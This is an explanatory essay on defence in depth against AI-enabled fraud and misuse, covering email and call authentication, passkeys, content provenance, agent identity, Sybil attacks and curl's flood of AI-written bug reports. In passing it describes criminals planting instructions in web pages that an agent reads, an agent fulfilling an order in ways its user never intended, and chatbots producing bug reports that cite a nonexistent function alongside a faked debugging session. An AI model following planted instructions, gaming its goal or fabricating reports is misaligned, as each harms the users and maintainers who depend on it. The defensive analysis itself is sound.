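The techniques that avoid most of these weaknesses cost more or would produce less capable systems, so companies have a reason to choose techniques with overlapping weaknesses. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their reasoning about each technique rather than measured failure rates.

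Averages understate the danger of shared gaps when attackers can search for them. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that Reason's model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. A determined attacker looks for the place where the holes line up, whereas a hospital's mistakes get through by chance. In the earlier example, 1.07% of attacks get through if attackers choose their attempts at random. Someone who can try easily and repeatedly has much better odds, and after finding the shared gap can use it again or tell other people about it. A company that runs its own model can close the gap and ban the account, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

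### Why different kinds of layer work better

Layers share fewer causes of failure when they rely on different facts. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and can check who its customers are. Suppliers can control reagents, the chemicals used in laboratory work, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Hospitals can prepare to treat the people who fall ill. If someone gets the model to help despite its training, they still have to obtain the reagents, and hospitals can still treat patients.

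| Layer | What it depends on | Does it still work if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately? |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | The model or a filter recognises a harmful request | Mostly not, because users can alter the model and leave out the filters |
| Identity checks | The AI company knows who its customer is | No, because there is no account to check |
| Controls on materials | Suppliers notice or refuse a dangerous order | Yes |
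| Recovery | Hospitals, backups or emergency services can limit the damage | Yes |

Publishing a model's parameters is therefore another common cause. It can remove the first two layers at once, however good each was, but it leaves the last two in place.

A layer that fails for different reasons from the others can be worth adding even if it misses many attacks. In the earlier example, a fourth layer that shared the old weakness and missed 10% of attacks cut the total from 1.07% to 1.01%. A fourth layer that missed half of all attacks but shared no cause of failure with the others would cut the total to about 0.54%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves more research attention than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

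Different kinds of layer can still depend on the same people. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site are not really independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and somebody still has to respond. Similarly, a misuse monitor and a DNA supplier may both raise an alarm, but neither alarm helps much if both go to the same overworked office. A general-purpose AI model could also weaken several kinds of layer at once, by helping the same person forge an identity document and plan laboratory work.

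Defenders have fewer kinds of layer to use against some threats. A cyberattack, for example, needs no reagents, so they have to rely more on secure software, identity checks and recovery measures, such as backups that an intruder cannot reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

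Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately make their backups different. They look for causes that could disable several parts together, then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. An AI company could do the same before adding another filter, by checking which attacks that beat its existing filters would also beat the new one.

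## What can authentication standards still prove?

Authentication proves where something came from by testing whether the sender controls what an impostor should lack, such as a secret key. It is a useful extra layer alongside filters, which judge what a message looks like, because AI can make a fraudulent message look just like a real one. Engineers added authentication to the email and telephone networks long after building them, so both networks provide evidence of how much it helps.

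### How a server checks an email

An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use the "envelope" address when they pass the message to one another, while the recipient usually sees only the "From" address. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forger can put a trusted organisation's address in the From line and send the message from somewhere else. Three standards work together to detect such forgeries.

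1. With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of an internet domain, such as bank.example, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks that the message came from a server on it. SPF does not cover the From address.
2. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a secret key to add a digital signature. The receiving server checks the signature with a matching public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the signed parts of the message on the way. A missing signature proves little, because the real sender may not use DKIM.
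3. With Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), the receiving server compares the domain in the From address with the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The message passes only if both belong to the same organisation. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which is to deliver them anyway ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). The owner can ask for reports of failures too.

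Suppose a criminal wants to deceive customers of a bank that uses all three standards.

| What the criminal does | Does the message pass DMARC? |
|---|---|
| Puts bank.example in the From line but sends the message from another domain | No, because the two domains do not match |
| Registers a similar-looking domain, such as bank-help.example, and sets up all three standards for it | Yes |
| Uses an unrelated domain but sets the display name to "Example Bank" | Yes, if the unrelated domain is set up properly |
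| Breaks into a real employee's account at the bank | Yes |

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, warns that a pass carries no "value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. A pass means only that the owner authorised the use of that domain. This is still useful because it lets a mail company judge a domain by its own past messages without blaming it for forgeries.

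### What Gmail's rules changed

For years these standards were voluntary, and few organisations used DMARC. Länge and colleagues cite measurements that put adoption below 5% before 2019. Google could require authentication because senders need to reach Gmail users. It began requiring some form of it in 2022, and *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. From February 2024, anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

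Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC* (2024) reports Google figures from October 2024 showing that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them so far that year. If both figures cover the same period, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells email authentication, repeats these figures and adds that 50% more bulk senders had begun to follow good security practice.

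That is a large change in how people send email, but it doesn't measure fraud. The total falls just as much when a shop starts signing its newsletters as when a forger gives up. Gmail users did report 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) credits security features that Google had launched over the past year, including new AI models, and doesn't mention authentication.

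APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, still counted 1,069,681 phishing websites in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first. The security company Darktrace (2026) found that 70% of the phishing emails it detected in 2025 had passed DMARC. This figure probably exaggerates DMARC's weakness, because mail servers may have refused many of the messages that failed. But it confirms that criminals can easily pass DMARC when they use their own domains or stolen accounts. More than 1.6 million of the 32 million phishing emails in Darktrace's data came from newly created domains.

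Google's rules also set a low minimum, since a sender could comply with a DMARC policy of "none", which does not block forged messages. Dark Reading reported that the number of domains with a valid DMARC record rose by 60% in two months, while the share enforcing a stricter policy fell from 18% to less than 14% over a year. Länge and colleagues found that, among the 100,000 most popular domains, the share with a DMARC record grew from 55.6% to 58.4% between April and December 2025. The share that refused all forgeries and collected reports grew only from 13.1% to 14.8%.

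*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found in July 2026 that, in a sample of the top million domains, 46.9% of those with a DMARC record had a policy that receivers should quarantine or refuse every failing message. This test is looser than the one Länge and colleagues used, and it leaves out domains without a record, yet more than half of the domains it covered had stopped at the minimum. Of these, 58,064 had published the same two-part starter record, with no address for reports.

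Some of this caution is reasonable. Forwarding can make an honest message fail, and a company that has forgotten to list one of its own mail services may lose orders if it switches to "reject". Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none", collecting reports and fixing any problems before moving to "reject". Few organisations have a strong reason to take that last step, since it mostly benefits the people who would have received the forgeries. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and may now temporarily or permanently reject messages that break its rules.

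### How phone companies sign calls

Caller ID is also easy to forge, a practice known as spoofing. US phone companies now use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to sign calls that travel over internet-based networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from the US communications regulator, describes how the standards work.

1. The caller's phone company decides how much it knows about the caller and gives the call a grade of A, B or C, known as an attestation.
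2. It puts the calling number, its own name and the grade into a small digital token, signs the token, and attaches it to the call with directions for finding its public key.
3. The token travels with the call through any other companies that carry it.
4. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to check the signature. It can then use the grade, along with other evidence, to decide whether to label or block the call.

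A phone company needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and only companies authorised by an industry body can get one. The certificate shows which company signed a call, so investigators can trace illegal calls faster. The grade that the company gives the call depends on its own judgement.

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, it can identify its customer, and it has verified that the customer may use the number. |
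| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but it has not verified the customer's link to the number. |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B. |

An A attestation means the signing company claims to know that the number is genuine. Even if that is true, the caller could be a fraudster using a number they are entitled to use.

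### The least careful phone company

*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) covers calls that customers of TransNexus, a vendor of call-signing software, received from other phone companies. Only 48.8% of the calls arrived signed, although this was the highest share in 20 months. Robocalls (automated calls) made up 1.9% of A-level calls, 6.4% of B-level calls and 8.4% of C-level calls, so the grades give some indication of which calls are robocalls. But there were about four times as many A-level calls as C-level calls, so the two grades included similar numbers of robocalls.

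The average also doesn't show that some companies give almost every call an A. TransNexus ranked the signing companies by the share of their calls that were robocalls, and the ten with the highest shares gave an A to 97.4% of the calls they signed. The American Bankers Association, whose evidence the FCC cites, examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

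In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The signatures were valid and correctly identified Lingo as the signer. But Lingo was supposed to check that its customer was entitled to use the numbers before signing, and it had relied on the customer's own statement instead.

Phone companies sign calls carelessly partly because they earn money from the calls they carry, and one witness told the FCC that some will accept any customer who pays. Small companies also have older equipment. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), which relays another vendor's data, 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025 was signed, compared with 17.5% between small ones. Criminals can also get around careful carriers with "SIM boxes", devices full of ordinary SIM cards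 that start calls inside a trusted network, so the calls receive an A attestation.

STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system, can revoke a company's right to sign. Its report for 2025 lists 99 revocations for unpaid fees, 99 for missing data and seven for companies that the FCC had removed from its database, but none for giving false grades. This is weak enforcement for a system that has more than 1,900 signers and charges the smallest only $450 a year.

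More companies have joined when required to. A 2024 FCC order made phone companies sign calls with their own certificates rather than someone else's. STI-GA authorised more than 550 new companies in 2025, up from just over 100 in 2024. Like Gmail's rules, the order increased participation but did much less to increase the careful checking that makes participation valuable. Card networks had similar power over shops when they introduced chip cards, and used it to change who paid for fraud.

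The FCC now proposes to make phone companies investigate the companies that send them calls. This may be easier than investigating every caller, since the FCC's database lists only 10,872 providers, whereas Americans have 471 million phone connections. A few carriers also appear to carry most of the illegal calls. In calls analysed by ZipDX, a conferencing company, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal ones. If large carriers refused calls from those 25, the honest majority would no longer share a grade with them. The proposal's weak point is that a banned operator may return under a new company name, so the FCC also wants details of owners and their previous businesses.

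### What AI imitation leaves intact

AI removes clues that people once used to spot fraud, such as clumsy writing or an unfamiliar voice. Darktrace reports that novel persuasion techniques appeared in 38% of phishing emails in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and treats this as a sign that criminals were using AI. A digital signature does not depend on those clues. Someone can copy a chief executive's voice perfectly and still be unable to sign a message with her company's key. Proof of origin therefore becomes more useful as imitation gets easier, provided recipients insist on it.

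A signature is secure only if nobody can undo the mathematics behind it, and AI has recently cast doubt on that condition. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on emails or phone calls.

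Anthropic and OpenAI said the encryption flaws their models found posed no immediate threat to the public. But the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Organisations can restore this precondition by switching to the "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The move will be harder for a small phone company or a hospital with old equipment, and DMARC's history suggests that many organisations will wait until somebody makes them switch.

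### Stolen accounts and passkeys

Authentication also fails when a criminal uses a real account. Darktrace found that nearly 70% of the incidents it saw in the Americas in 2025 began with stolen or misused accounts. An email from a stolen account can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it comes from the organisation's own servers.

Passkeys remove one common way of stealing accounts. When someone creates a passkey for a website, their phone or computer makes a public key, which the website stores, and a secret key, which stays on the device or in an encrypted password manager. At each login, the website sends a fresh random number, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the secret key. The website checks the signature with the public key.

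A browser will use a passkey only on the website the user created it for. If a convincing AI-written email leads someone to a fake bank page, the browser has no passkey to offer there, and the user has no password to type in. This is a stronger defence than training people to notice suspicious messages, because it still works when a message fools them.

Apple, Google and Microsoft all build passkeys into their products, so by 2026 most people with a recent phone or computer could use them. But many websites still accept passwords as an alternative, so a criminal can steal the password instead. Criminals can also use a cloned voice to persuade a helpdesk to reset the account, or use malicious software on the device to copy the token that keeps a user logged in after signing in with a passkey. A login is therefore secure only if every way around it is secure too, much as a phone network is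 trustworthy only if everyone who signs its calls is careful.

### Signing photographs and recordings

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has applied the same idea to images, video and sound. A camera or editing program that follows its standard attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the hash no longer matches.

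Several camera makers and Adobe's editing software support the C2PA standard. Google has built it into its Pixel 10 phones, and OpenAI attaches C2PA records to images its models generate. But a record is of little use if it disappears before anyone sees the picture. Screenshots usually lack the original record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload.

Most genuine pictures still have no C2PA record, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery, just as a missing DKIM signature is not evidence of a forged email. Labels on AI-generated images are also limited, because someone who runs an open-weight image model can leave the label off. The standard is therefore more useful for proving that a picture came from a particular camera or news organisation than for catching fakes. Even a picture with a proven source can mislead, because a photographer can stage a scene or point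 a signing camera at a fake on a screen.

A newspaper can make good use of such a record because it knows the photographer, can check the file and can ask about the scene. Someone who sees the same picture on social media has little basis for judging whether it is authentic unless the website displays the record and they recognise the signer.

### Identity for AI agents

An AI agent that books travel or changes computer files acts on a user's behalf. The simplest way to set one up is to give it the user's password, but then nobody can tell the agent's actions from the user's, and it can do anything the user can. Identity standards for agents are meant to show separately which program is acting, who authorised it, and what that person allowed it to do.

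Much of the current work adapts existing tools. OAuth, a standard that many websites use, lets a user give a program limited permission without sharing a password. For example, the program might be allowed to read a calendar but not delete entries, and the permission can expire after an hour. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which also publishes the email standards, took up a proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which an automated program signs its requests to websites. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, has users sign a "mandate" that records what an agent may buy for them. These standards are much newer than those for email, and there is no comparable record of how well they work.

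Even a perfect identity standard would also not stop an authorised agent from doing the wrong thing. Like the boat-racing agent, a shopping agent could fill an order in a way its user never intended, and its signature would still be valid. Authentication could show which agent placed the order and help settle who should pay, but only limits on the agent's permissions would reduce the damage. A spending cap of £100 limits the loss whether the agent has misunderstood its instructions or a criminal has planted new ones in a web page it read.

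An agent with permissions so narrow that it must ask before every step saves its user little time. When there are many requests, people also tend to approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as sending money or deleting backups, and to let the agent do the rest within fixed limits.

### Privacy and exclusion

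Stronger proof often requires collecting more personal information. Under the FCC's proposal, phone companies would collect copies of government IDs from the owners and leaders of the companies that send them calls, along with their citizenship and country of residence. A store of these documents would attract thieves. The FCC acknowledges the danger and promises that its rules will not require companies to collect and share sensitive data without safeguards.

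Some forms of authentication work without a legal name. A passkey proves that the holder of an account has returned. Each website gets a different key, so websites cannot use the keys to link a person's accounts. A passkey does not prove that each account belongs to a different person, which remains a problem for services that count votes or reviews. A C2PA record can identify a camera or publisher without naming the photographer, which matters if the photograph could put the photographer in danger.

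Strict checks can also shut out honest people. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C because of how they reach the network. If phone companies treat a C as a sign of spam, deaf callers may not get through.

Small email operators have a similar complaint. Berezin found that the share of popular domains running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, and that a new server now struggles to get its mail accepted at scale. Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of these domains. This concentration lets a few companies impose a standard, but it also means that one outage or mistaken filtering rule at either company can affect a large part of the world's email.

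Passkeys can exclude people who share a phone, cannot afford a recent one or lose their only device. A bank can let these customers prove who they are by phone, but a criminal with a cloned voice can then try the same. Recovering an account at a branch or with a second device registered earlier is safer, but slower and more expensive for the bank.

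## Can reputation systems withstand unlimited fake identities?

A passkey can prove that the same account holder has returned, and a signature can prove which domain sent an email, but neither proves that the account holder or sender is honest. Reputation systems help people judge honesty from past conduct. They give strangers a reason to behave well only if a good record is worth keeping and a bad one is hard to escape. AI mainly threatens the second condition, because one person can now use it to run thousands of convincing accounts and abandon each one when a service catches it.

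Buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay comment on each other after a sale. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two studies suggesting that negative comments lowered the prices sellers could get, at least for some products. One buyer told them that after a mix-up, a seller had sent him a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller presumably expected a negative comment to cost more than the cheque.

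A bad reputation has much less effect on someone who can change names. Friedman and Resnick retell the story of a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined other groups under new identities, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. She was claiming to be dying of AIDS when she was last heard from.

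### How an email blocklist works

Blocklists let mail servers share reputations, so a server can refuse a known spammer it has never dealt with.

1. The list's operator sets up spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Some sit in the hidden text of web pages, where only address-collecting programs find them. Others are old addresses that their owners abandoned long ago.
2. When a message reaches a trap, the operator records the IP address of the server that sent it. An IP address is the number that identifies a machine on the internet.
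3. If there is enough evidence, such as repeated trap hits or complaints from users, the operator adds the address to the list.
4. When that server next tries to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its address, finds it on the list and refuses the message or treats it as suspicious.
5. The listing ends when it expires or when the server's owner fixes the problem and persuades the operator to remove it.

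A blocklist can cut a sender off from every organisation that uses it. This penalises a company that has used the same server for years much more than it penalises a spammer who can rent another server the same afternoon.

Wrongful blocklist entries hurt honest senders most. If 200 small businesses share a mail server and one of them sends spam, customers of the other 199 may stop receiving invoices. A charity can hit a spam trap by writing to an old supporter whose address has since become one. Stricter lists catch more spam but make more of these mistakes, and the people harmed often have no contract with the list's operator.

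### Why newcomers pay for cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to work out how much a community loses when its members can easily change names. In each round, players pair off at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get one point each if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. At the end of each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and newcomers take their places.

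If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains one extra point but loses two in the next round, when their new partner retaliates. If players can get new names for free, a cheater can avoid retaliation by returning as a newcomer.

One solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. This removes the incentive to cheat and then change names, because the cheater would have to go through the newcomer stage again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. The average score per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α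 = 0.1), the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit. If they stay for four (α = 0.25), it loses about 14%.

Honest newcomers bear much of the burden when a system distrusts new identities. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. New mail servers similarly have trouble getting their messages accepted.

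Dues work on people who want to keep playing and who use one name at a time, but they are much less effective against someone who can build up thousands of good records at once and then use them all to cheat.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many false identities to defeat a system that counts or rates participants. For example, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017.

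Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows why attacks using fake identities are hard to rule out. When strangers meet on a network and no trusted authority can identify them, two accounts can directly prove that they belong to different participants only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time.

A service might ask each account to solve a puzzle that takes an old phone one minute. An attacker whose computer is 1,000 times as powerful can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and so pass as 1,000 people. If the service tests accounts at different times, the attacker can reuse the computer for one account after another, without limit. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If newcomers need three members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls three accounts can admit any number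 of others.

Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority, a system would have to test every identity at the same time, and all participants would need nearly equal resources. If it also accepted identities that others vouched for, it would have to require more vouchers than there were dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

A trusted authority could prevent Sybil attacks by giving each participant only one identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. Somebody also has to cancel lost or stolen identities.

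Some reputation systems depend on an authority without making this obvious. Blocklists, for example, work partly because the organisations that hand out IP addresses have a limited supply. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows only about 4.3 billion. With IPv6, the newer kind, a single home connection often gets 2⁶⁴ addresses (about 18 quintillion), so a blocklist has to cover whole ranges and may block more innocent users.

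Many open services can tolerate some fake accounts, so Douceur's result does not mean that every open service will collapse. For services that can tolerate them, the price of an extra identity matters more than whether someone can get one.

### What a fake identity costs

Suppose a fake account costs 10 cents and the service blocks it after three messages. If each message earns a fraudster 2 cents, the account brings in 6 cents, a loss of 4. If AI makes the messages more persuasive and each one earns 5 cents, the account brings in 15 cents, a profit of 5, even though the service still blocks it after three messages.

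The fraudster breaks even at 3.3 cents per message. The service could make the attack unprofitable again at the higher yield by blocking each account after one message, or by making accounts cost more than 15 cents each.

These prices are realistic. Many services text new users a code to check that they have a phone number, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index that tracks what vendors charge for codes from more than 500 services. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 and applies the example's limit of three messages to them.

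| Country where the account is registered | Average price of one verification | Earnings per message needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 2.7 cents |
| UK | $0.10 | 3.3 cents |
| US | $0.26 | 8.7 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1.08 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $1.64 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But a buyer does not always need an account from the target country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about a US election without most readers noticing its origin. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, so foreign accounts stand out. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Strict SIM rules therefore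 probably protect a country's WhatsApp users better than its Facebook users.

The list price also understates what some buyers pay. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many services now block.

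Someone who wants to cause damage rather than make money may not care about breaking even. A government that wanted to send 100,000 messages at three per account would need 33,334 accounts, which would cost about $3,300 at 10 cents each or $164,000 at the Japanese price. Expensive accounts can limit the size of such a campaign, but they do almost nothing to stop an attacker who needs only one account to succeed.

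### Fees, waiting periods and trust graphs

A service can make fake identities more expensive by charging for accounts. Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee works badly when some people are much richer than others, because a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat will keep out honest people with little money. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to paid subscriptions, and add that a fee won't stop the most profitable kinds of abuse.

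A deposit is fairer than a fee because honest users get their money back. But they still need the money up front, and somebody has to decide who loses their deposit, which isn't necessary with a fee.

A service can also give new accounts fewer privileges until they reach a certain age. This slows down an attacker who has just arrived, but one who plans ahead can open thousands of accounts and wait. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) warns that fake participants can behave well at first and then do damage that far outweighs their earlier good conduct. AI makes this easier because it can post plausible messages from each account while the account ages.

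SybilGuard uses a trust graph, a map of which users trust one another. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to each other, but can link them to the rest of the network only by winning real people's trust. The system looks for large groups of accounts with few links to everyone else, and limits how many accounts it accepts for each of those links. This is better than simple vouching, where three bad accounts can admit a million. But it assumes that real people's trust is hard to win, and a chatbot can befriend thousands of people over time. Trust graphs can also shut out honest people who have few connections.

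### Phone companies that come back

The FCC acts as a trusted authority for phone companies. Each company must file details of its business and its measures against illegal calls in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies may accept calls directly from a company only if it is listed in the database, so removal is a severe penalty.

But the penalty lasts only if the owner cannot return under another name. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a July notice of proposed rules, says the database must stay ahead of bad actors' ability to "enter (or re-enter)" it. The FCC wants to require more information from companies, screen out bad ones before they enter, and keep those it has removed from returning.

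The database identifies companies, and one person can set up several. Linking each company to its owners would make a bad record harder to escape. An operator could still pay someone else to pose as the owner, but that is harder than registering another company.

### Personhood credentials

To make identities scarce, Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that would let users prove to a website that they are real people without revealing who they are.

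1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The check relies on something physical, such as a visit or a passport.
2. The applicant stores the credential on a phone or computer.
3. When the person opens an account, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. It proves that the person has a valid credential and has not already used it on that website.
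4. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. Neither the issuer nor other websites can use the credential to link it to the person's other accounts, even if they work together.

Friedman and Resnick had proposed something similar in 2001. They compared it to putting a slip with a new name in a sealed envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, so the intermediary certifies the name without seeing it.

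A website that accepts these credentials can enforce a lasting ban without knowing who the banned person is. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. With five issuers, someone could have up to five accounts on a website, which allows some privacy but not a large network of bots.

Credentials would still have a price, because people could sell or lend them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential. People would use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts over to AI. Usage limits and regular renewal would make this more expensive. If a verified account cost $20, the fraudster in the earlier example would have to earn $6.67 per message to break even. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not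 exist.

The scheme also relies on AI being unable to break advanced cryptography. Adler and colleagues assumed this in 2024, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make the assumption less certain.

A serious objection to credentials is that they could exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts might then look like they came from bots. Even people who have credentials may speak less freely if they don't trust them to protect their identity. Criminals could also trick users into uploading a passport to "renew" a credential.

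*Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) argues for giving the most influential accounts less anonymity than others. This would not affect most users, but it would do little about thousands of fake accounts that each have few followers.

Adler and colleagues think credentials are less likely to exclude people if websites require them only for optional extras. That seems sensible for a free trial or a verified badge, but is harder to apply to a public consultation, where the organisers need to count people but should not ignore those without a credential.

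### Bug reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. The project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for reports of security flaws. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts what happened when people began asking chatbots to write the reports. About one report in six had described a real security flaw, but this fell to one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 blamed a function that did not exist and included a faked debugging session.

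Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, but early data suggested even this might not make much difference.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if the flaw was real. Someone who was right once in 30 reports would pay $300 and get $20 back. But a researcher who was right once in six would also lose money, paying $60 for every $20 received. People would have to be right more than half the time to profit, so the charge would probably have discouraged useful reports too.

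Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports to curl had practically disappeared by spring 2026. This happened because AI tools had become good enough to find real flaws, not because of any penalty. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, curl confirmed about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, close to the old rate of one in six.

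The better reports created a new problem because there were so many. In October 2026 curl received about ten a day for several days, and Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* says each one takes hours or days to process. Reputation does little to reduce this workload, because even trustworthy reporters can send more than a small team can handle. In November a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by Anthropic, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic rated 44 of them low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

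To cope, the project now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, though someone with several accounts could get round this. Since 26 October it has also handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help, as Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* explains. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws before a fix is available, but reports of serious flaws stay private.

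In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* calls this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". Fake identities could not get around the pause because it applied to everyone, but that also meant honest researchers had to wait until August to report what they had found.

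## Can professional anti-abuse teams keep up with automated attackers?

A bank can't pause its search for fraud the way the curl project could stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Banks, email providers, online platforms and AI companies employ anti-abuse teams to handle cases that authentication and reputation can't resolve, such as a customer with a valid login and a clean record who suddenly starts sending money to strangers.

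### What the teams do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the AI company's investigators, describes a cycle that is much the same in other industries.

1. **Detect.** Automated tools, other staff or outside partners notice something suspicious.
2. **Investigate.** An investigator reviews the activity to learn what the user was doing and how.
3. **Attribute.** If there is enough evidence, the team works out who is responsible.
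4. **Disrupt.** The team bans the accounts involved.
5. **Strengthen.** Engineers use the findings to improve filters and policies.
6. **Share.** The team tells governments, other companies or the public what it learned.

The people who lost their accounts then change their methods, and the cycle starts again.

| Team | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments, account history and identity documents | Delay a payment, close an account or report a customer |
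| Email provider | Sending servers, links and users' spam complaints | Filter messages or refuse a sender |
| Online platform | Posts, sign-up details and links between accounts | Remove posts or suspend groups of accounts |
| AI company | Requests, the model's answers and payment details | Block a request, demand identification or ban a user |

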